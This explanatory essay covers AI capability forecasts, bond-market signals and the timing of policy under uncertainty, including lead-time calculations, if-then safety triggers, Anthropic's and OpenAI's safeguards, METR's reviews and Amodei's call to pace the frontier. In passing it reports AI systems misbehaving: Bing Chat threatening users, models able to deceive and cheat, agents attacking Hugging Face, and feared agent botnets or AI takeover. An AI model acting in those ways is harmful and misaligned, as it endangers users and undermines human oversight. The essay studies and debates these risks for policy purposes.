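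A data centre carries the same risk. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on one that will be useful for five years, and its investors want a return of 10% a year. The data centre must earn about $26 billion a year after running costs. If customers arrive two years late, it must earn about $49 billion a year, because it has only three years left and the amount it owes investors has grown. A long effect lag can therefore make the investment fail even if AI becomes as capable as the trend predicts.

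So far, AI companies' revenue has grown faster than forecasters expected. But companies may invest for reasons other than confidence that the trend will continue. An executive who gives it only a 30% chance of continuing may still spend heavily if missing it would destroy the company. The size of the investment shows that the trend is worth betting on at these stakes, but not that it will probably continue.

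Investment in data centres also affects whether the trend continues, because it adds computing power for training, which is one of the trend's main causes. If investors lose confidence, companies will have less to spend on training and the trend may slow, which would seem to confirm the investors' doubts.

Investment in AI also affects people with no stake in it. Demand from data centres made memory chips scarce in 2026 and raised the prices of phones and computers. Buyers pay those higher prices whether or not AI ever earns back the investment.

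### What bond prices add

The share prices of AI companies are a poor guide to whether investors expect AI to transform the whole economy, because they can rise just on the expectation that those companies will take profits from others. Shumer reported that software companies lost $1 trillion of market value in one week of February 2026, which is consistent with investors expecting AI companies to take some of their profits.

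Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish therefore look at real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. Their argument in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* is that people save less if they expect to be much richer soon, since extra money will then matter less to them. People also save less if they expect to die soon. With less saving, borrowers have to offer higher rates. A simple version of the theory is

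r = ρ + θ × g + δ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people prefer money now to money later, θ is how strongly they want to even out their spending over time, g is the growth rate they expect, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. Transformative AI should raise r whether it enriches everyone or kills everyone. Chow and colleagues support the theory with data from many countries, in which higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates.

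Suppose ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and δ is zero. Growth of 2% then gives a real interest rate of 3%, and the 17.1% growth that Anthropic's staff implied gives about 18%. The American government's 30-year inflation-linked bonds paid about 2.5% in 2025, so bond investors did not share the staff's expectations.

Investors could have thought explosive growth possible even though real interest rates were low. If they gave a 10% chance to lasting growth of 17% and a 90% chance to 2%, average expected growth would be 3.5%, and the real rate would rise by only 1.5 points, ignoring any adjustment for risk. Government borrowing and central banks can move rates by that much on their own. Low rates are therefore strong evidence that investors aren't confident of explosive growth, but weak evidence that they rule it out.

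In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined American bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks, whereas a growing belief in transformative AI should raise them. In their model, the fall means that investors came to expect lower growth or to think extreme outcomes, good or bad, less likely.

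One explanation is that investors had expected even more from the new models, since prices respond to surprises rather than to progress itself. The sample is also small, and other economic news arrived in the same weeks. All the releases came before METR published its chart, so the study can't show how investors have reacted to the chart.

Markets could also be wrong. Investors who expected explosive growth would have to bet against the bond market for years before being proved right, and no one could collect on a correct bet on human extinction. Superforecasters badly underestimated AI's progress, and bond traders have no obvious advantage over them. Prices are most useful as a summary of what people with money at stake believe, and until at least 2025 those people did not expect AI to transform the economy soon.

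## Deciding when to act on an uncertain trend

A bond investor who misjudges AI can sell within a day, but a government that needs a new law, or a hospital that needs safer software, may have to start years before the danger is clear. The *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, aims to help policymakers deal with this "evidence dilemma". In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues explain that AI capabilities change quickly, while researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about the effects on society. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work or do harm, and those who wait may leave society exposed.

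Acting too early and waiting too long can both be mistakes. Some governments decide which models to regulate by the computing power used to train them. Such a rule can miss some of the most capable models, because developers have since learned to improve models by using more computing power when the models answer. But waiting can be just as hard to undo, because a developer who has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can't recall them if the model later proves dangerous.

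Several AI companies faced the dilemma in 2025, when they tested whether new models could help someone make biological weapons. They could neither prove the risk nor rule it out, and they added safeguards anyway, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The United Nations' experts described the same difficulty in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*.

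The 2025 edition of the safety report gave sudden leaps in capability as an example of a case where waiting could make protection impossible. Waiting can have the same result during a steady trend if the danger arrives before anyone can finish preparing.

### How early preparation has to begin

Suppose a protective measure takes P months to prepare and must be ready when some indicator, such as the time horizon, reaches a critical level. If the indicator doubles every T months, work has to begin when it stands at this fraction of the critical level:

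2^(−P/T)

If capability doubles every 3.6 months, it doubles five times during 18 months of preparation, so work has to begin when capability is at one thirty-second of the critical level. If it doubles every seven months, it doubles about 2.6 times in that period, and work can wait until capability reaches about one sixth of the critical level.

| Lead time | Starting level if T is 3.6 months | Starting level if T is 7 months |
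|---|---|---|
| 6 months | about 1/3 | just over 1/2 |
| 18 months | 1/32 | about 1/6 |
| 36 months | 1/1,024 | about 1/35 |

A working month (167 hours) serves here as an illustrative critical level. At the slow rate, a measure that needs 18 months to take effect has to begin when the horizon is 28 hours, just above METR's latest figure of 27. At the fast rate, it had to begin at about five hours, the level of Claude Opus 4.5, so a measure begun now would be eight and a half months late.

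Published figures also lag behind the models that companies use internally. If the latest figure is three months old, the starting level for an 18-month measure at the fast rate falls from 1/32 to 1/57.

In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox says policymakers should watch the slope of METR's chart more than its latest point. Fox, who helped write the safety report, says it doesn't matter whether Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon was 12 hours or 16. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, that difference moves a deadline by only six weeks. By contrast, changing the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 lowers the starting level more than fivefold.

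The least certain input is the critical level. Nobody knows what time horizon a model would need to carry out a devastating cyberattack, or whether time horizon is the right indicator. A tenfold error in the critical level moves the deadline by a year at the fast rate and by almost two years at the slow one.

Lead times can also change. DCNews' *Yoshua Bengio, unul dintre pionierii AI, compară momentul actual al inteligenței artificiale* reports that Bengio has compared the present with early 2020, when governments took unprecedented measures soon after they understood the danger of COVID-19. It also reports a warning from 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society that once the problem is obvious to the public, there may not be enough time left to intervene. Both could be right, because alarm can shorten the time a parliament needs to pass a law but does much less to shorten the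 time engineers need to replace the software in a power grid.

### When early action is worth its cost

Knowing when work must begin doesn't settle whether the work is worth doing. Suppose early action costs 1, in any unit, and a late response costs 20. Early action would avoid half of that 20. Let p be the chance that, without early action, the danger arrives before the response is ready. The expected costs are

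waiting: 20p

acting early: 1 + 10p

Acting early has a lower expected cost than waiting when p, the chance of being late, is above 10%. At 30%, for example, the expected cost is 4 for acting early and 6 for waiting. In general, acting early is worthwhile when p exceeds the cost of the action divided by the loss it would avoid.

The measure's effectiveness therefore matters as much as the forecast, and someone who accepts every forecast about AI can still reasonably oppose a law that wouldn't work. If early action avoided only a tenth of the loss from acting late, it would be justified only if the chance of being late exceeded 50%.

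The calculation assumes the choice is to act now or never, but waiting can bring information. Suppose the chance of being late is 20%, and a study due in six months will show for certain whether early action is needed. Acting now has an expected cost of 3. Waiting for the study saves the cost of unnecessary action in four cases out of five, but later action avoids less. If it would still avoid 8 of the original 10, waiting has an expected cost of 2.6, which is better than acting now. If it would avoid only 5, the expected cost of waiting rises to 3.2, which is worse. At the fast rate, AI goes through 1.7 doublings in those six months, so the harm from waiting for a slow study may outweigh the value of its results.

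The sum also leaves out how easily people can undo a mistake. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and proposed guaranteeing itself access to private messages. Courts and later governments reversed these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. But the effects of delay can also be hard to undo. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the early internet as an example of technical choices that lasted long after their risks had become clear. A reporting rule that expires after two years, which is easy to undo, needs much weaker evidence than a permanent ban.

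False alarms do further harm if they lead people to ignore the next warning. Suppose that unnecessary early action does 2 units of damage to the credibility of later warnings. The expected loss from acting early is then 3 + 8p, and acting early is worthwhile only if the chance of being late exceeds 25%, instead of 10%.

This concern is fair, but people can raise it at any level of evidence. In 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, a cancer doctor told Congress that there was no need to act on tobacco without a thorough understanding "and then having to retract".

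### The case for acting now

Some forecasters think we should no longer wait for more evidence. After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland wrote that if an AI able to replace human researchers is coming in 2027, it is extremely urgent to pause or greatly slow frontier model development. He would prefer an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also called for a pause until security and the control of AI are much better. Christiano thought AI could take over within six to twelve months.

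The case for a pause is strongest when a dangerous system would arrive before any adequate protection could be ready. If the system is nine months away and a safeguard takes 18 months to build, the safeguard will be nine months late even if work on it starts today, unless a pause delays the system by at least that long.

But a pause also has a lead time, because rival companies have to agree to it and governments may have to check that they comply. It also costs far more than drafting a rule. If it cost 5 in the earlier example instead of 1, the chance of being late would have to exceed 50%. Losing control of AI would be much worse than a loss of 20, as advocates of a pause would answer, but their case then depends on how likely such a disaster is.

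### Whether forecasts of disaster can justify restrictions

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI's economic effects to take decades, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody can estimate the probability of AI causing human extinction well enough to inform policy. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and scientists can estimate how often huge asteroids strike from the frequency of small impacts. Extinction by AI has neither comparable past cases nor a dependable theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard the published probabilities as guesses.

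Estimates of extinction risk vary widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. We can't tell who is right from forecasters' records on other questions, because those records barely reflect errors in very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except for never giving a probability below 1%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to reveal this flaw with a common scoring rule.

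When the possible loss is enormous, however, even a low guess at its probability is enough to justify almost any action. If a late response meant a loss of 20,000 instead of 20, acting early would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.01%, far below even the superforecasters' figure. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief worthwhile because the reward is infinite. They hold that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

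Their argument is strong against an expensive restriction justified by a single estimate of the probability of extinction. It is much weaker against using METR's chart, because they accept that forecasts of test scores and economic effects are more meaningful. People can check those forecasts within a few years and learn which forecasters to trust. The doubtful step is inferring a catastrophe from a longer time horizon, and METR's data do not address it.

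One reader replied that the same uncertainty applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development would probably make extinction more likely. No past cases support that claim either, and the reader was right to ask why it deserves more confidence.

### Resilience as an alternative to restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor make reducing uncertainty a leading goal of policy. Their main approach to catastrophic risk is resilience, the ability to withstand harm and adapt to it. They develop the idea in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In their view, a restriction needs more justification if it responds to harm that hasn't happened, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking.

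They also doubt that restricting access to powerful models would achieve much, because rival states can match the best models within months and freely available models are only months behind. Computer security offers a more hopeful precedent. Automated tools that anyone can download have long been far better than people at finding certain flaws in software. Software makers used the same tools to repair their own products, and they had fuller access to the code.

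Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to extend this kind of defence to schools, hospitals and power grids, and to pay experts who report flaws. They also recommend better screening of synthetic DNA orders to help prevent biological attacks. Such measures are useful even if AI turns out to pose little danger, so a false alarm wastes much less.

They concede that adapting to earlier computer threats was painful, and that restricting access to AI might help defenders in the short run. They also accept that slow adoption by businesses does not protect against misuse.

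Resilience still requires early decisions because it takes a long time to build. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves explain that it requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and that the US government is bad at all of these. If protecting hospitals and power grids takes three years, work has to begin when capability is at about 1/35 of the dangerous level at the slow rate, or 1/1,024 at the fast one. A restriction that delays the danger by six months would then be worthwhile if defenders used the time.

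Part of the dispute is about how much time there is. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor think in decades, whereas the *AI 2027* team expects the decisive advance in two to ten years. A three-year programme can wait for better evidence if the advance is 20 years away, but would finish too late, even if it started now, if the advance is two years away.

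### How much evidence to demand

Calls for evidence-based policy can mean different things. Bommasani and colleagues count predictions, simulations and comparisons with past technologies as evidence, along with harm that has already happened. They point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. They want policymakers to ask how much AI adds to existing risks, such as those from search engines. They also want rules that produce better evidence, such as outside testing, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and requirements to publish safety information.

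Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in 2024 that highly committal policies should be reserved for risks that meet a high standard of evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that such a standard can prevent people from gathering the evidence it requires. AI companies hold much of the information and choose what to release. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, for example, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong.

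A record without accidents can mislead as well. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it broke apart in 1986. Even if every launch had carried a 10% risk of disaster, the chance of nine successes in a row would have been 39%.

Casper and colleagues also warn that an industry facing regulation benefits from endless calls for research, which tobacco and fossil fuel companies used to delay action for years. This history is a reason to ask who is demanding more evidence, but it doesn't show that a particular AI risk is real. The evidence against tobacco in 1965 was also far stronger than today's evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe.

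Casper and colleagues' most useful proposal is to separate two kinds of rule. A substantive rule limits what developers may do with AI, like a ban on a food ingredient. A process rule governs how developers work and can require disclosure, as food labelling rules do. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt disclosure rules immediately. They list 15 measures, including registering frontier models and reporting serious incidents. Most of these require only paperwork, some of which large developers already do.

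The two groups largely agree on such measures. They differ more over whether to prepare stronger rules while the evidence comes in. If researchers need a year to produce the evidence and officials then need 18 months to prepare a rule, the process takes 30 months and has to begin at about 1/20 of the critical level at the slow rate, or 1/320 at the fast one. If officials draft the rule during the research, 18 months may be enough. A high standard of evidence does little harm when a government can act within weeks of meeting it, but it can rule out timely action when preparation takes years.

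### Triggers fixed in advance

An if-then commitment lets people agree on a response without agreeing on when they will need it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises in advance that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, called the trigger, certain protections will be in place, and that it will delay the model if they aren't. People who expect the capability soon can agree to this because they can expect the protections soon too, while people who think it is decades away are agreeing to little more than regular tests.

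In Karnofsky's main example, the trigger is a model that could guide a malicious novice through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He suggests imagining a novice with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, and setting the trigger at a chance of success above, say, 10%. Once a model met the trigger, the developer could release it only if determined users reliably failed to get such help from it. The developer would also have to store the weights where terrorists were very unlikely to steal them.

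Nobody can safely run that experiment, so testers use substitutes. Volunteers might attempt comparable laboratory work with harmless materials, or a model might answer questions that human experts have already answered. These tests are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably well short of the trigger. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by requiring protections once the tests show the capability is near.

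The lead-time formula gives the required buffer. If capability doubled every 3.6 months and protections took 18 months, the developer would have to start work on them at 1/32 of the dangerous level, when few people would see any danger. A promise to pause removes the need for such a large buffer, because the developer can stop until the protections are ready. The promise therefore works best when one developer controls both the model and the protections, and when people believe the developer would stop.

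Karnofsky doesn't expect voluntary promises to hold back companies that see a large profit, and he thinks regulation will eventually have to replace those promises. Early commitments may include escape clauses that let a developer drop them if a less careful rival is about to overtake it. He also warned that the tests and safeguards might not be mature enough if dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years. Triggers also don't suit harms that build up through many small incidents, because there is no single point at which to act.

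People may also move a trigger as they become used to what AI can do. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, imagines triggers that people might have written in 2020, such as a model that appears to deceive people or only pretends to share their goals. It argues that models have now met or nearly met all of them, and that AI companies should therefore pause. This argument is too easy to make in hindsight, when one can choose triggers that models have already met. But the post is a good argument for writing down triggers, each with a test and a number, before anyone knows which model will meet them.

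### Plans for early and late arrival

Mowshowitz argues in thezvi that a plan should not depend on fully automated AI research arriving after 2027, but should have a fallback in case the crucial events do come later. He puts the chance of an AI able to take over AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, so he considers both cases likely enough to plan for. He has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if companies built it in 2027.

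A ten-year resilience programme is too slow if the danger comes early. A six-month emergency pause is also inadequate if the danger comes in 2032 and nobody has decided what to do after the pause.

Preparing in stages does better, as the earlier cost example can show. Suppose drafting and testing a measure costs 0.2 now, and finishing it costs another 0.8, spent only if a trigger is met. The measure is ready somewhat later than if all the work began now, so it avoids 8 of the cost of acting late instead of 10.

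| Plan | Cost if the danger comes early | Cost if it comes late or never | Average cost at a 20% chance of early arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 20 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Do everything now | 11 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Prepare now, finish when a trigger is met | 13 | 0.2 | 2.8 |

With these numbers, the staged plan is cheapest for anyone who puts the chance of early arrival between 3% and 29%. A sceptic at 5% and a worried forecaster at 25% can therefore support the same preparations. For someone at 50%, doing everything now is cheapest.

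The staged plan depends on people noticing that the trigger has been met and then acting on it. If they don't, they suffer the full loss from being late, on top of the resources they used to prepare. At a 20% chance of early arrival, doing everything now has the lower expected loss if people fail to notice or act on the trigger more than about one time in six.

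## What AI companies have done on the strength of forecasts

Several AI companies have written triggers into their safety policies, and since 2025 they have had to decide whether their models meet them. The first important decisions concerned biological weapons.

### Safeguards for a risk nobody could rule out

Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 includes training a model to refuse harmful requests. At ASL-3, Anthropic adds software that screens conversations as they happen, pays outsiders to find ways around it, and guards the model's weights more closely against theft.

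In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having shown that the model was dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) explains that the company was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them, though it could still do so for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4. In one trial, people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25%, while those who used Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63% (±13 points), though all the Opus 4 users still made critical mistakes.

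Anthropic had set its threshold for this trial at 2.8 times the internet-only score, and Opus 4 reached 2.5 times. But the margin of error ran from 2.0 to 3.0, so the true figure could have been above the threshold. For Sonnet 4, the top of the range was 2.1. If Anthropic had required proof of danger, it would have released both models with the weaker safeguards.

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs code for its user, as highly capable in biology and added safeguards. It did so even though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

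### Observed and expected triggers

In both cases the companies were unsure what an existing model could do. A trigger can also depend on what a company expects its next models to do, which gives more warning but is harder to check.

Suppose a company must act when its research runs at twice the normal speed. Research now runs at 1.6 times the normal speed, and that figure rises by 0.1 a month. If only observed speed counts, the company will have to act in four months. If speeds forecast for the next six months also count, it had to act two months ago, when the figure was 1.4. The second rule leaves enough time to build a safeguard that takes six months.

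However, the result now depends on the forecast. If the company's researchers expect gains of only 0.05 a month, they will forecast a speed of 1.9 in six months, and the trigger won't be met. Outsiders can repeat a test on a released model, but they can't easily check a forecast about models that don't exist yet. A company that wanted to avoid its obligations could choose a lower forecast.

### Anthropic's threshold for research acceleration

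Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a trigger for AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. For AI research, the threshold is two years of progress in one year, whether the company observes that pace or expects it.

In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet the threshold and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. Its tests were no longer much help in showing this. On one set of research tasks, the model scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 limit Anthropic had set for ruling out that a model matched an entry-level researcher. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It reported that none of them saw more than a 50% chance that better tools could make the model a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

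METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined this evidence. The lowest answer the survey offered was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so 16 people who all put the chance at 40% would have given the same result as 16 who put it at zero, even though a 40% chance is far from very low.

Five of the 16 people had at first given higher answers. After contacting them, Anthropic said the five had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR found that one of the five never directly answered the question, although Anthropic had counted that person as a no.

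METR's most important objection was that the survey question was about replacing a researcher. The survey could therefore miss a large acceleration in which AI ran every experiment and analysed every result while people still chose the direction of research. METR nonetheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because its own tests and months of public use had turned up no sign that the model could automate research.

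By its next risk report, in August, Anthropic could no longer say that little had changed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a large majority of the code Anthropic added to its products. But the company estimated that this made its research less than twice as fast. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic also raised its risk estimate for misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and had no plan to release an internal model called Model 2.

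In its review of that report, METR was less sure that Anthropic was still below the threshold. This is hard to judge partly because "twice as fast" can mean twice the earlier pace or twice the pace without AI. METR's October estimates put Anthropic at about 2 by the first measure, which meets the threshold, and at 1.7 by the second, which is close to it.

Anthropic also changed some of its triggers during the year. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the trigger for novel weapons had covered AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The August report accepted that Anthropic's models might give some attackers significant help, but judged that they didn't meet the new wording. The new wording may describe the danger better, but a company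 that rewrites a trigger as its models approach it should expect people to doubt its reasons. An outside audit would have helped, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, had the power to request one but had not done so.

When METR published its assessment on 5 November, Ajeya Cotra said the threshold seemed to have been crossed already, based on her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy (quoted by thezvi). Sam McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat.

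Five days later, in the amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The trigger as written allowed this. The approach avoided a longer argument about whether the true figure was 1.7 or 2, and Anthropic didn't have to concede that its August judgement had been wrong.

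### What the threshold obliged Anthropic to do

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company has committed to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of aims for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes these goals as "ambitious but achievable". For biological and chemical weapons, by contrast, it promises to keep at least ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do.

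Anthropic's obligation was once much stronger. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original 2023 policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause in version 3.0, released in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that promises by one company no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as cited in Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

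Anthropic got an early warning from its trigger in November, but the company sets its own goals and grades its own progress. If the safeguards are late, the policy no longer requires Anthropic to delay its models.

### Amodei's call to slow down

Two months before that announcement, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the whole industry should move more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

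Both reasons start from observations, but the case for acting in September depends on extrapolating from them. The Hugging Face attack did little economic damage, so it is a reason to slow down only if later agents have the same faults and are much more capable.

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
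2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei did not propose that companies stop training models. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when some researchers called for one, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling powerful AI. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study those faults directly. He wrote that if slowing down gave them "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains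 why we must slow the pace* lists what companies would work on in that time: more careful operations, alignment, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Amodei also wanted more time for public debate.

The closer the critical level is, the more companies would have to slow down to gain a given amount of time. If it is a year away at today's pace, gaining one extra year requires halving the pace, and gaining two requires cutting it to a third. If METR's estimate is right, half of Anthropic's present pace is roughly its pace in 2024 and most of 2025, which hardly anyone thought slow. But if the critical level is six months away, as Amodei feared for the botnet, gaining one extra year requires cutting the pace to a third.

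### What companies did and what they proposed

Amodei's main rivals supported him within days. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit independent evaluators too. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote "Dario is right" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Of the three, only Altman promised anything specific. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies train on, disagreed with Amodei's call.

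The Indian Express reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little more than two weeks before releasing the model to a limited group of users. OpenAI's largest planned training run reportedly remained on hold while the company put new guardrails in place. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 10% in two weeks, so the completed pause can only have made a small difference to the trend. The delay to the largest run could matter much more, depending on how long it lasted.

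Companies have gone furthest in carrying out the part of Amodei's plan that concerns evaluators. In October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff employee-like access and could not veto their reports, though it could require narrow redactions. This was a change from the spring, when Anthropic held a general veto over METR's review of its February report but did not use that veto. OpenAI followed in November with four outside organisations, whose publications it may redact or ask to delay.

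Later in November, Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a law with five elements: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He wanted a federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. He still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, citing the risk that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, AI's benefits, and his belief that companies could build it safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

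| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Stronger biological safeguards | In place at Anthropic and OpenAI since 2025 |
| Holding back Model 2 | Anthropic announced in August that it had no plan to release it |
| Pause in training GPT-6 Astra | Completed, a little over two weeks |
| Hold on OpenAI's largest training run | Reported in September |
| Embedded evaluators | Begun at Anthropic and OpenAI, with limits |
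| Industry-wide limits on the pace of progress | Proposed |
| Legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Proposed |
| Agreement with authoritarian governments on pace | Proposed |

Withholding a model from release protects the public from its misuse but does not necessarily slow development. Model 2 was one of the unreleased models behind the acceleration that METR measured. Axios noted in August that Anthropic was not slowing its work overall.

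### Whether the call served Anthropic's interests

Some critics read the September essay as salesmanship. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suggested that spending billions on a race to build the largest models may not be the best sales pitch. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto described reactions ranging from "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" to the view that pacing is nowhere near enough and the technology must be stopped.

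The timing explains the suspicion, since Anthropic filed publicly for its initial public offering (IPO) six weeks after the essay. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that by 10 November Anthropic and its existing shareholders were seeking up to $64.4 billion from the offering, at a price that could value the company at about $1.02 trillion. Anthropic had released two new versions of Claude the day before.

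Anthropic had expressed this view before September. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes an earlier report in which the company said that slowing AI development would likely be good if it were possible. This weakens the idea that Amodei invented the concern for investors, but the conflict of interest remains, because Anthropic had been preparing to sell shares since at least June.

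Anthropic's finances are a better guide to its motives than its timing is. The company had $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Slowing down alone and losing customers would be very expensive for a company with those bills. An industry-wide slowdown would cost it far less and might preserve its position near the front. Amodei says openly that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work without giving up commercial advantage.

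A proposal can serve a company's interests and still be right. A law that requires good brakes benefits carmakers whose cars already have them, but it also protects pedestrians. A proposed rule is better judged by whether it would reduce the danger and whether someone other than the company would enforce it. Amodei also argued that complying with a new AI law should not protect companies from being sued for harm they cause through carelessness. A company seeking only to protect itself would have no obvious reason to want that.

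### Whether it bound anyone

A stronger criticism is that the call bound almost nobody. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would admit evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. He also read the filing as presenting recursive self-improvement as the company's core business plan and warning that it would lose to rivals if it failed to achieve it. In September, Amodei had written that recursive self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". METR's figures, which include models that finished training as late as October, show no sign of Anthropic slowing down.

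Anthropic's answer, like Kaplan's, is that a single company can achieve little by stopping. If its nearest rival is three months behind, stopping delays the first dangerous model by three months at most, and then the less cautious company leads. This is a good argument against one company pausing indefinitely, but a weaker one for making no binding promise at all, because a company could commit in advance to a particular pace if named rivals accept the same limit and inspectors. If each company waits for the others to move first, a slowdown may never happen even if all of them sincerely support it.

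The evaluators are the main exception, but Mowshowitz argues in his response to the second essay (thezvi) that the promise has been only partly kept. Companies have not given evaluators the full access of an employee, he says, because the companies also have trade secrets to protect. He doubts that required risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to game them, and points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California law and kept a separate one as its real policy. He still supports the evaluators and most of Amodei's legal proposals, but wants to know who would judge the reports and what would happen to a company that failed.

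## What governments have done before effects are visible

Only a government can fine an AI company for breaking a safety promise or order it to slow down. But lawmakers usually have to decide which models a rule covers before anyone knows what those models can do. The European Union and California dealt with this by writing laws that cover models based on how much computing power goes into training them, which developers know in advance.

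### Computing power as a stand-in for capability

Developers measure training compute by counting arithmetic operations. For a standard language model the total is roughly

C = 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training text. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so C is about 3.8 × 10^25.

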